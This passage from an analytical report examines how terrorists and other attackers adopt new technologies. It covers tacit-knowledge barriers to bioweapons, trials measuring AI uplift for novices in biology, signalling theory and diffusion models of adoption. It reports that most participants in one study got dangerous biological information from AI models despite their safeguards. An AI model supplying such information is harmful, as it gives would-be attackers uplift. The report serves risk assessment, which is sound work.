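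Organisation matters as much as skill in her account. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a scholarly discussion of the book, summarises how management, politics and secrecy affected the two programmes. The American programme suffered from poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority. In the Soviet Union, rigid planning, shortages and secrecy led staff to focus on following procedures and sometimes to fake results. These problems made the Soviet programme inefficient, but it still produced hundreds of tons of one agent.

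These histories are an imperfect guide to terrorism. The two states wanted arsenals for war, whereas a small group might settle for much cruder weapons. But no terrorist group has had comparable money, laboratories or freedom from the police.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They and their co-authors work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and arrange laboratory skills by how long a novice needs to acquire them:

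| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers for novices, but think critics exaggerate the difficulty of those at the top. American universities awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems.

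These figures show that ordinary laboratory skill is common, but not that it is enough for a weapon. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to harm requires only foundational skills, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviewees describe skills that even excellent civilian scientists lacked. They may disagree partly because they have weapons of different size and quality in mind.

Kits, commercial services and automation can also reduce the skill a user needs. Tacit knowledge can sometimes become explicit, although RAND notes that this may require a large investment. Once a company has put the result into a product, every customer benefits. In her introduction to the roundtable, Lynn Eden describes how synthetic biology was standardising biological components and automating DNA construction, and how newer gene-editing methods were easier to use than earlier ones. She asks which skills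 such tools will still require.

According to George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that new tools, including AI, require new expertise to deal with the problems they create. Both sides could be right about the same product. A kit may replace weeks of practice at one step but still leave its user to choose the right kit, combine it with others and work out why the result is wrong. Beginners would then get further before failing, and a larger share of the remaining work would require expert judgment.

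### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, pursued both chemical and biological weapons. According to RAND, it believed it needed unconventional weapons to defend itself and advance its apocalyptic agenda. Most groups have no such motive and never start such a programme. Aum's chemical weapons killed people, but terrorists' attempts at biological weapons have usually been complete failures, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley.

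A covert group has to trade secrecy against skill. If no single person can have all the necessary expertise, the group needs several specialists who share what they learn, and each one it adds might talk or attract attention. A state, by contrast, can keep the whole team in a guarded laboratory for years.

Al-Qaeda looked for expertise outside its ranks. Rosenau, Parachini and Daly (2005), in a RAND briefing, cite Osama bin Laden's contact with Pakistani nuclear scientists as a reason for concern about nuclear or radiological terrorism. Such contacts could have given the group explicit knowledge and perhaps introductions to other people, but hardly a trained workforce. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites research from the 1990s, also based on interviews with weapons scientists, that found a civilian physicist needs five to ten years to become a nuclear weapons physicist. A nuclear programme also has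 to obtain scarce nuclear material.

Money does not remove these delays quickly. The American biological programme had a government's resources and recruited from Harvard, MIT and Cornell, yet its scientists still spoke of the work taking two decades. But two well-known terrorist programmes are a very small sample, and groups that gave up early may have left no record. The history supports the view that skill and organisation have been serious obstacles, but it is not enough to estimate how much easier the work would have been with a patient, knowledgeable assistant available at any hour.

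### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

Researchers have tested how much AI helps by giving some people AI and others only the internet, then comparing how well they do. An early RAND experiment randomly assigned teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model. The plans' viability did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64), but the experiment had only 15 teams and used models from summer 2023.

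By early 2025 the models had improved greatly. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) by one of the researchers behind a later laboratory trial. Such a score shows that the model has useful knowledge, but not that a beginner could get the right answer out of it or act on that answer.

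*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could at least get the answers. Its 57 participants, who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, worked on difficult problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI could use several models, including o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four question sets with expert scores.

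That is a large effect, and the whole interval lies well above 1. But the study was not fully randomised, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI. All of them also knew when they had AI, which may have affected their effort.

Asking people to write attack plans tests something closer to what a terrorist would do. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a large Amazon study in which non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used an AI model, another used only a search engine, and a third drafted plans without the model, then used it to revise them. Experts who did not know which group had written a plan rated its accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

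Gupta and colleagues distinguish between help with writing a new plan and help with improving an existing one. In every domain, some of the AI-assisted plans were rated as matching an expert's instructions, but the study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological plans. A model can therefore give expert-level instructions without improving much on what people could already find. The ratings are also opinions about written plans that nobody had to carry out.

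### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest trial in which novices did the physical laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. From late June to late August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

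The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the time, mainly the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and GPT-4 families, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added near the end. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so safeguards do not explain the result.

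Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the study's main outcome. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 (p = 0.759). The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

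So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant result if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

Other measures tended to favour the AI group, which had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In one of these, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

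Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that the effect was positive was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. It is still the best available estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped novices in a laboratory, and the benefit was probably modest.

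The participants' behaviour helps explain why the benefit was so much smaller than in Zhang and colleagues' study. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a physical technique that text can only describe. The AI group's belief that AI was useful weakened between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

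The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Their success rates would therefore overstate what a novice could achieve alone. AI might have helped more, or less, with the parts the trial left out.

### How far the 2025 result applies to newer models

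The result may be due to the difficulty of hands-on work, which would remain however good the models became, or to bad advice from the 2025 models, which newer models might not give. To find out, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND. They focused on a task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method at a computer before doing the physical work.

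A lack of practical skill seems to have stopped fewer people in the AI group than the original analysis suggested. In that analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the right ones, and only 12 of the 56 completed the task, so a lack of skill appeared to have stopped the other 44. But many of the 56 had requested several options, including wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 33 people used the right materials in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used the right method.

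If 29 people were in a position to succeed and 12 did, the success rate for the physical work was 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly written questions less well.

If better advice had led all 60 people to use the right materials and method, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This rough estimate is probably too high, because those who made the right choices may also have been better at the physical work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks, so it does not mean that twice as many people would have completed all three. Of the 29 who did choose the right materials and method, 17 still failed, and a lack of tacit knowledge could explain many of those failures.

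No laboratory trial of similar size seems to have been published with the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and say that newer specialised models and tools that automate laboratory work could change it. The 2025 trial is good evidence that a model can score well on written tests without making novices competent in the laboratory. It is weak evidence that the newest models would help novices only modestly, because some of the failures came from errors that those models no longer make.

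### Novices, experts and tools that do the work

A tool can raise novices' skill, multiply what experts can do, or do the task itself. If 1,000 people want to carry out an attack and ten already have the skill, a tool that brings 5% of the other 990 up to that level adds about 50 capable attackers, for a total of about 60. A tool that only doubles what each expert can do leaves the number at ten, although those ten can do as much as 20 could before. A tool that does the whole task makes the original skill almost irrelevant, so if half of the 1,000 people can get it, there are about 500 capable attackers.

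How much a tool raises a novice's chance of success depends on how close the novice already was to succeeding. Someone whose chance was one in 1,000 still has a very small chance after a 1.4-fold improvement. A modestly useful tool would mostly enable people who were already close, such as students with some laboratory training. Other obstacles also remain, which may be why forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

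Experts in biology, like skilled hackers, know what to ask a model and can catch its mistakes. The trials of novices do not measure how much experts gain from this help. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of scientists using its Claude models for risky biological research (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The cases do not establish that any of the scientists meant harm, but they show that the people best able to use such help may already work in laboratories. If AI mainly makes existing experts more capable, the number of capable attackers grows little, and the danger depends on how many experts want to attack and how much more each could do.

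An established group can also benefit from new technology without acquiring a new weapon. In *Network Technologies for Networked Terrorists*, Don, Frelinger and colleagues (2007) expected future communications technology to make terrorist groups modestly more efficient, mostly in supporting activities, without dramatically improving their attacks.

Tools that do the task themselves would most change how many people could carry out an attack. On many of Zhang and colleagues' computer-based problems, AI models scored higher alone than novices did using them, so the novices' involvement lowered the scores. The same may be true of computer intrusion, where the strongest models can already break into test networks unaided. In a laboratory, a person still has to do the physical work unless machines can do it.

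Once a tool can do the whole task, the number of capable attackers depends mainly on who can access it and whether its safeguards hold. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous biological information from the models despite the safeguards.

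## What attackers want their methods to signal

An attacker who has a tool and can operate it may still reject it because of the message its use would send. Terrorists in particular attack to influence people who are mostly far from the scene. They therefore benefit from the message a method sends to enemies, supporters or rivals (its signalling value) as well as from the damage it does. Signalling value can count for or against a new technology, so it can shorten or lengthen the adoption lag.

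### Why a threat needs a costly signal

Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), described terrorism as a form of communication by groups too weak to get their way by force. Such groups have to change what others believe about their strength and determination. Words alone rarely do so, because a bluffing group would say the same things. These groups therefore usually need a costly signal, which is an action that demands more sacrifice than a bluffer would accept. If al-Qaeda had announced on 10 September 2001 that it would kill 3,000 Americans unless the United States left Saudi Arabia, the threat might have caused some concern, but far less than the attacks did.

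Suppose that being believed is worth 10 units to any group. A committed group loses 6 units by carrying out a suicide attack, because its members accept the deaths, while a half-hearted group loses 15. Only the committed group will attack, so people who see the attack can infer that the group is committed. If a remotely controlled weapon does the same damage but reduces the losses to 1 and 3, both groups will attack, and the attack no longer shows which kind of group carried it out.

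An unusual weapon may be evidence of a group's ability, because it suggests that the group has money, skill or powerful friends, at least until anyone can buy the same weapon or rent the same software.

Kydd and Walter think terrorist groups mainly signal to the government whose policy they want to change and to the people on their own side whose support or obedience they need. Mihell-Hale (2024) extends their theory to weapons and targets in a doctoral thesis, *Calibrated Killing*, and adds the enemy's public, which can put pressure on its government. Rival groups also watch, although Kydd and Walter think terrorists seldom attack to send them a message. All these audiences see the same attack, so a weapon that frightens the enemy may also disgust the group's own supporters.

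### Five strategies and the weapons they favour

Kydd and Walter identify five strategies of costly signalling: attrition, intimidation, provocation, spoiling and outbidding. A group can pursue several at once.

In a campaign of attrition, a group tries to convince a government that a policy will keep causing deaths until the government drops it. Kydd and Walter expect weapons that can do enormous harm, especially nuclear and biological ones, to attract such groups. But the threat is of future attacks, so the government must believe that the group can repeat what it did. A new weapon that worked once, perhaps by luck, is weak evidence of that. In the early 1990s Yahya Ayyash, Hamas's chief bomb maker, urged the group's leaders to move beyond stones and slingshots and raise the death toll of the Israeli occupation. He was arguing for attrition, but he specialised in bombs, which were already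 an established weapon.

A group that uses intimidation tries to show a population that it can punish people who disobey and that the government cannot protect them. The victims' neighbours have to know who carried out the attack and why, and an attack with a simple weapon can make both clear. The Taliban, for example, beheaded the principal of a girls' school to deter others from educating girls. A new technology would help mainly if it let a group find and reach people who were previously safe.

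A group that uses provocation wants the government to respond with indiscriminate violence that drives moderates towards the group. A novel method could help by frightening the public into demanding a visible response. Kydd and Walter note that democratic leaders may then choose a crude measure over a discreet, more precise one. But an attack that nobody can trace would give the government no one to strike, and an extremely deadly weapon might backfire by making even a harsh response look justified.

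Spoilers try to wreck a peace process by persuading the enemy that moderates on the terrorists' side are weak or untrustworthy. The timing of an attack matters far more for this than the technology used. Kydd and Walter give the example of the seizure of American hostages in Tehran in 1979, three days after Iran's relatively moderate prime minister had met the US national security adviser.

In outbidding, groups compete for the same supporters, and Kydd and Walter define it as trying to show greater *resolve* than rivals. Sacrifice demonstrates resolve better than equipment does. The competition could therefore produce more suicide attacks and no new weapons, even though the desire to stand out makes outbidding seem the strategy most favourable to new technology.

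Mihell-Hale tested whether a group's strategy predicts how sophisticated its weapons are, using ten groups, two for each strategy, in campaigns between 1970 and 2014. He expected sophisticated weapons under every strategy except spoiling, where he expected groups to start with basic ones and escalate if those failed. His predictions held for both groups under each of the other four strategies, and partly for spoiling. However, he judged sophistication against local conditions, so an ordinary gun could qualify where guns were scarce. Sophisticated weapons also tend to do more damage, so groups that cared only about damage might have chosen them too.

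Talibova and Wayne (2017), in *Do the Means Match the Ends?*, took a different view of attrition, arguing that groups with limited aims, such as changing a policy, would pursue it with cheap, simple weapons that allow frequent attacks. Groups with sweeping aims, such as overthrowing a government, would turn to provocation and choose "sensational" weapons that attract attention. Their working paper covers 69,540 attacks by 600 groups from 1970 to 2015. In attacks where they could classify the weapon, groups with sweeping aims used sensational weapons 56% of the time, compared with 49% for groups with limited aims.

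That difference is small, and the category includes every bomb and firebomb as well as chemical and biological weapons. The paper also infers each group's strategy from its aims. A few groups dominate the data. Half of all the groups carried out five attacks or fewer, while the most active one carried out 5,314. The result suggests that political aims influence the choice between guns and bombs, but it provides almost no evidence about technologies terrorists have yet to adopt.

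### Adding the signal to the sum

The earlier comparison of weapons by expected effect left out their messages. With the message included, an attacker chooses the method with the highest value of

operational effect + signalling value − cost and risk.

The table applies this to an imaginary group with three options. The units are arbitrary, and the effects already allow for the chance of failure.

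| Method | Operational effect | Signalling value | Cost and risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bomb | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Computer sabotage that looks like a breakdown | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Armed drone, the first in the region | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Without the signalling column, the totals would be 3, 4 and 0, and the group would choose sabotage. When signalling is counted, the group chooses the drone, which does the least damage. If it cannot get a drone, it sticks with the bomb, even though sabotage would do nearly twice as much damage.

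Sabotage that causes a power cut is a poor signal because nobody knows an attack has taken place. The group could claim responsibility, but anyone can claim a power cut, so it would have to publish proof and perhaps reveal how it got in. A method can also lose signalling value by offending supporters, or by removing the visible sacrifice that made earlier attacks convincing. In all these cases, the need to signal delays adoption of a new method by attackers who already have the means to use it.

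Novelty and rivalry instead favour new methods, but their effect may not last. If other groups soon copy the drone and its signalling value falls to 1, its total also falls to 1. The group then goes back to bombs unless drones have become more effective or cheaper. A group that wants attention can therefore try a new method without adopting it. Kydd and Walter, who leave advertising out of their five strategies, similarly argue that it may matter at the start of a conflict but does not sustain a long campaign.

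The sum is a simplification because its parts affect one another. In a campaign of attrition, damage is a large part of the signal. A failed attack can make a group look incompetent, which gives groups another reason to value reliability. In a suicide attack, the loss of the attacker's life makes the signal believable.

### What jihadists object to

*Understanding Salafi-Jihadist Attitudes Towards Innovation* (Winter, Maher and al-Tamimi, 2021) found that jihadist groups don't reject new technology on principle. It drew on thousands of internal Islamic State documents, hundreds of doctrinal texts and a 575-page manual that leaders of both al-Qaeda and Islamic State have cited. The Arabic word for innovation, *bid'a*, is a term of condemnation, but in these circles it refers to heretical innovation in religion. Jihadist writers distinguish a civilisation from its material products, and treat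 most products, such as mobile phones, as neutral because they don't express a belief the way an ornamental crucifix does.

Jihadist writers rarely discuss a technology's merits. They argue about how to use it and, above all, whom they are permitted to harm with it. Islamic State told its fighters not to plant bombs where they would hurt Muslim civilians if there was an alternative. Suicide bombing was once controversial because Islam forbids suicide, but jihadists now regard it as settled doctrine, which suggests that religious objections can fade when a method is useful enough.

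Winter and colleagues also found that Islamic State's supporters celebrated the mere fact that it had used drones in battle. The drones were therefore useful as propaganda even apart from the attacks they filmed. Hezbollah and Hamas had achieved little in earlier attempts to use drones against Israel, so Islamic State's use of them was a novelty, and armed drones later spread widely. Their signalling value may have encouraged early use, but Islamic State also used drones to find enemy positions and direct attacks as they happened, so it would have had good reason to keep flying them without an audience.

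Jihadists have adopted communication technology especially readily. Before the internet, extremist preachers in Saudi Arabia spread their ideas on audio cassettes. Jihadists later moved to websites, password-protected forums, social media and encrypted messaging. This fits the view that communication is central to terrorism, although these tools were also cheap and easy to use.

Winter and colleagues chose to study bombs, communications and drones because jihadists had been most inventive in those areas, which may make the movement look more receptive to new technology than it is. They also note that jihadist organisations tend to be doctrinally conservative and that leaders often have to push innovation. Their evidence shows that doctrine is no general barrier to new weapons, but not that jihadists adopt them quickly.

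### Legitimacy and authenticity when a machine writes the message

Generative AI raises a problem that phones and drones do not, because it can write the message itself. In *AI Extremism*, Baele and Brace (2024) identify four benefits for extremist propagandists: more material, a wider reach across languages and formats, less labour and new ideas. They also identify drawbacks, namely lower quality, which they expect better models to fix, and two risks to reputation.

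One risk of using machine-written material is "legitimacy hazard". A cleric or ideologue who secretly publishes it may lose all standing as an authority if someone reveals the secret. The other risk, "authenticity depletion", threatens even groups with little interest in religious or intellectual authority. A movement that relies too heavily on synthetic material may start to look as if it has no real people or convictions behind it, and lose followers to rivals. Legitimacy hazard depends on the secret getting out, but a movement can lose authenticity gradually even when everyone knows that a machine produced the material.

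Better models won't necessarily remove either risk. In an experiment reported in *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* (Baele, Naserian and Katz, 2024), leading experts had trouble telling AI-generated text from real posts by incels (members of a misogynist online subculture) and real paragraphs from Islamic State magazines. Convincing text is less likely to give its author away, but a defector or a rival could still expose them.

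Baele and Brace therefore expect extremists to use AI for peripheral propaganda and leave the central material to people. Islamic State might use it for supporters' social media accounts and for magazines, but not for religious edicts or poetry. Baele and Brace also expect groups that are losing ground to take more risks and use AI for more important work. A growing number of Islamic legal opinions restrict how AI may be used, and Baele (2026) reports in *Generative Artificial Intelligence* that members of Islamist forums debate which AI tools their religion forbids. This is consistent with the finding that jihadists see technology as neutral, because a phone only carries a preacher's words, while a language model may replace them.

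One campaign seems to have accepted both risks. Supporters of the Islamist preacher Muhammad Qasim circulated fabricated recordings of well-known Islamic scholars endorsing him. The campaign's three main hashtags attracted more than 540 million views on TikTok. Baele and Brace conclude that mass-producing such material reduces a movement's legitimacy and authenticity, but they do not measure the loss, and the view count measures only the material's reach.

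These risks apply mainly to propaganda. A group that quietly used AI to translate a document or choose a target would risk much less of its reputation, because its followers would not be judging the AI's words.

### Criminals and states

Most profit-seeking criminals want to avoid attention. Fraud works best when the victim notices nothing, so fraudsters benefit from methods that are hard to trace. A terrorist group using such a method would lose much of its message. Extortionists are a partial exception, because they need victims to believe that the threat is real and that payment will end it. A sample of stolen data is a signal that is hard to fake, like a terrorist's attack but on a much smaller scale.

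Criminals who sell tools or look for partners also need a good reputation among their peers, which could encourage or discourage them from using new methods. A new technique can impress other hackers, but a seller whose AI product fails will lose customers, and many forum members are already sceptical of such products. Reputation probably matters less than profit to established criminals and more to newcomers without a track record.

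Kydd and Walter leave states out of their theory because states face such different opportunities and constraints. A government may avoid a method it has mastered because the victim could identify the government and retaliate, and neither side could be sure how far the conflict would escalate. Secretly sponsoring others reduces that danger. Baele and Brace describe how one country could use AI to amplify extremists in another, sometimes without the extremists' knowledge. Such an operation depends on local people believing that it is local, so it would fail if they recognized the state behind it.

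Governments also have reason to save a secret tool for later. Suppose a way into an enemy's network would be worth 100 units in a war, and using it today would gain 20. If using it today carries a 30% chance that the enemy finds and closes the route, the expected loss is 30, so the state should wait. But if there is also a 40% chance that the enemy will close the route anyway before any war begins, the tool is worth only 60 and the expected loss falls to 18, so the state should use it now. AI that helps defenders find their own weaknesses sooner could therefore lead states to use their secret tools earlier.

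Both kinds of restraint can end abruptly. A state that has prepared a method for years may go from no visible use to heavy use in the first days of a war, whereas a group that lacks skill has to learn the method first. Years without attacks are therefore weak evidence that a state can't carry them out.

### Telling a signal from a lack of skill

A group that ignores a new weapon may dislike what the weapon would signal, or may be unable to use it. The group's own explanation is little help, because a group that cannot build something has reason to claim that it chose not to. Mihell-Hale relied largely on groups' statements and other public material to connect strategy with weapons, and such material is itself part of the signalling. Private documents, such as the internal Islamic State records that Winter and colleagues used, are better evidence, but those records mostly concern technologies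 the group did adopt. The researchers still said that policymakers needed to find out how far jihadists want drones and unconventional weapons for prestige.

Several observations would favour signalling over lack of skill:

- a group masters a method, then leaves it unused although it would do more damage than the group's usual weapons;
- a group uses a tool for anonymous work but not for work that carries its leaders' names;
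- a new rival appears, and a group takes up a more striking weapon without having gained members, money or training.

Talibova and Wayne came closest to separating motive from capacity. After controlling for a group's size, age and ideology, and for conditions in the country it attacked, they found that sweeping aims raised the odds of using a sensational weapon by about 27%. Groups with tens of thousands of members had about a third the odds of groups with a few dozen. If resources were the main limit, the largest groups should have used such weapons most. But the pattern also fits Koehler-Derrick and Milton's practical explanation, that small groups cannot risk many shootings.

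AI-written propaganda is a cleaner test because it requires so little skill. Baele and a colleague deliberately limited their time and resources but still produced convincing extremist text with GPT-3, a language model that was already old by 2024. Yet in 2026, Baele described extremists' use of generative AI as "sporadic and disjointed". Fear for their reputation explains this better than lack of skill does, but extremists may also worry about surveillance or already have all the text they need.

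Comparing AI use in anonymous posts with AI use in leaders' statements would help separate these explanations. If concern for reputation holds extremists back, AI should be common in the posts and rare in the statements, but if they have no need for more text, it should be rare in both. Baele and Brace predict the split between core and peripheral material, but they support it with reasoning and a few cases rather than a count.

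## How a new method spreads among attackers after a slow start

Habit, lack of skill and worry about the message an attack sends keep some attackers from new methods for longer than others. A few groups try a method early, others wait until they have seen it work, and some never take it up. The share of eventual users who have started therefore tends to follow an S-shaped diffusion curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Everett Rogers, who popularised the theory of diffusion in 1962, divided adopters into innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%), the early majority, the late majority and laggards.

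Rogers also listed five properties that help an innovation spread. It should improve on what people already use, suit their needs and experience, be simple, be easy to try before committing, and produce results that others can see. A commercial drone does well on the last two, because anyone can practise with one in a field and its camera films the results.

Genest (2019), a master's thesis titled *The Exploration of Terrorist's Use of Unmanned Aerial System*, applied this scheme to terrorists' use of commercial drones. Genest judged that drones were at the "early adopter" stage and predicted that many more groups would use them. Drone attacks did become much more common. But calling the current users early adopters already assumes that many others will follow.

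### The Halle attack and the four-phase curve

On 9 October 2019 a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, where people were observing Yom Kippur. He had made three weapons from steel, wood and 3D-printed plastic, and he said one of his aims was to prove that improvised weapons were viable. He failed to get inside and killed two people nearby. His weapons jammed three times, which probably saved many lives.

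It would be easy to conclude that printed guns were not much of a threat. Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear (2020), in *Terrorists and Technological Innovation*, argued in the online magazine Lawfare that this would be a mistake, because violent non-state actors often do badly with a new technology before they become good at it. They described four phases:

1. Early adoption: a group tries the technology, and its first attempts mostly disappoint.
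2. Iteration: companies improve the product for their ordinary customers, and the group benefits from the improvements while it learns.
3. Breakthrough: the group's success rate rises sharply.
4. Competition: companies and governments develop countermeasures, and each side adapts to the other.

Terrorists' use of social media went through all four stages. Anwar al-Awlaki, a preacher and commander in al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, posted sermons on YouTube that inspired many plots, but he used the site much like a blog and rarely coordinated with the people he inspired. Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who joined Islamic State, contacted recruits directly on Twitter. He mobilised them faster than anyone before him, but the authorities noticed the messages and arrested nearly all the recruits. Later Islamic State planners moved to encrypted apps and coached attackers from a distance. One planner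 in Raqqa coordinated with the team that killed more than 30 people in Brussels in March 2016. Social media companies removed more of the group's material that year, which greatly reduced its following.

By Hussain's time, the group's remote recruiting had improved a great deal, and its main remaining problem was secrecy, which better apps then made easier. Someone who counted only arrests and failed plots at the time would have thought that remote recruitment didn't work.

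*Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* (Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones, 2019), the longer study behind the article, presents the curve as a frequent pattern, not a law. Some groups never get past their early failures, and others begin with a stunning success followed by disappointing attempts. These exceptions are realistic, but they make the curve hard to test, because a failed attack could belong to the first phase or to a method the group never masters. The study also rests on two detailed cases, social media and drones, and attackers eventually succeeded with both. It gives good reason not to dismiss a method because of a bungled attack, but much less reason to expect the method to spread.

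The four-phase curve shows how well a method works for its users, and the diffusion curve shows how many users it has. The two are connected because a breakthrough makes the method worth copying for other attackers.

### A model of imitation

In 1969 Frank Bass published a model of how consumers take up new durable goods. In his model, people adopt a product either independently or because others already have it. The chance that a remaining non-user adopts, per unit of time, is

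p + qF,

where p is the rate of independent adoption, q is the strength of imitation and F is the share of eventual users who have already adopted. Since only the remaining 1 − F can still adopt, the share grows at the rate

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

If nobody has adopted at the start, the solution is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t)).

With p = 0.01 and q = 0.5 per year, a non-user's chance of adopting starts at 1% a year and reaches 26% a year (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5) when half of the eventual users have adopted. Adoption grows fastest after about 7.7 years (ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q)), at 13 percentage points a year, then slows because fewer non-users remain. The table compares this case with three others.

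| | p = 0.01, q = 0.5 | p = 0.02, q = 0.5 | p = 0.01, q = 1 | p = 0.01, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted after 2 years | 3% | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| Adopted after 4 years | 12% | 21% | 36% | 4% |
| Adopted after 8 years | 53% | 71% | 97% | 8% |
| Fastest growth | Year 7.7 | Year 6.2 | Year 4.6 | At the start |

Doubling p makes the fastest growth come a year and a half earlier, and doubling q makes it come three years earlier. A cheaper or better-packaged tool might raise p, because more attackers would try it without an example to follow. Publicised successes, travelling instructors and online markets would raise q.

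The first row shows why early data are uninformative. In a population of 100 potential attackers, the model predicts about three users after two years with imitation (q = 0.5) and about two without it. Even without imitation, chance would produce three or more users about a third of the time. After eight years, the model predicts 53 users with imitation and eight without it.

Early counts are also a poor guide to how many attackers will eventually adopt a method. With 50 potential users and a p of 0.02, about three will have adopted it after two years, the same as with 100 potential users and a p of 0.01. After eight years, the totals are 35 in the first case and 53 in the second. An analyst who has seen three attacks cannot tell which case applies, or whether three groups tried the method and everyone else ignored it.

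A breakthrough may also change q. Attackers have little reason to copy a method that has only failed, so q might be 0.05 for the first five years and jump to 0.5 once somebody succeeds. In that case, 5.5% will have adopted the method after five years and 49% after ten. An analyst who assumed that q would stay at 0.05 would have predicted 12% for year ten.

The model fits attackers less well than shoppers because it assumes that users never stop, that all non-users are equally exposed to users, and that the number of eventual users is fixed. In practice, police arrest users, defenders block methods, and many groups have no contact with one another. A steep rise in use also doesn't prove that groups are imitating each other, since a war or a cheap new product can lead many of them to adopt a method independently at about the same time. For the same reason, the growth of AI-assisted hacking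 doesn't prove imitation.

### How suicide bombing spread

The spread of suicide bombing is a good test of whether groups learn from one another, because the equipment is cheap. Horowitz (2010), in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, cites a figure of $150 for a bomb. Changing the organisation is much harder. A group must find people willing to kill themselves and train them differently, since they won't need to escape or withstand interrogation. It also loses a member in every attack. Horowitz expected the change to be harder for established groups, whose members owed their status to expertise in other methods.

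He began with 823 terrorist groups recorded between 1968 and July 2006. Many had carried out only one attack or killed nobody, and some may never have existed, so he limited the analysis to the 233 groups that had carried out several attacks and killed at least one person. He then used logistic regression to estimate how each of several factors changed the odds that a group had ever used suicide attacks.

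With the other factors held constant, a strong link to al-Qaeda multiplied a group's odds of adopting suicide bombing by about six and a half, and each additional year of age reduced them by about 5%. The age effect was concentrated in religious groups, whose estimated chance of adopting fell from 50–60% in their first five years to 15% by year 22. Other groups had a low chance at any age. Nationalist aims had no significant effect, which counts against the political scientist Robert Pape's theory that foreign occupation drives suicide bombing.

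Horowitz also found that almost every group that adopted the method had a direct or indirect link to an earlier user. In 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians, mostly Hamas members, to Lebanon, where they apparently trained with Hezbollah. Al-Qaeda sent operatives to Hezbollah to study its 1983 attack on the US Marine barracks in Beirut, and used what they learned in the 1998 bombings of American embassies in East Africa. The Provisional IRA never adopted the method, perhaps because it judged an operation's success partly by whether its members stayed safe.

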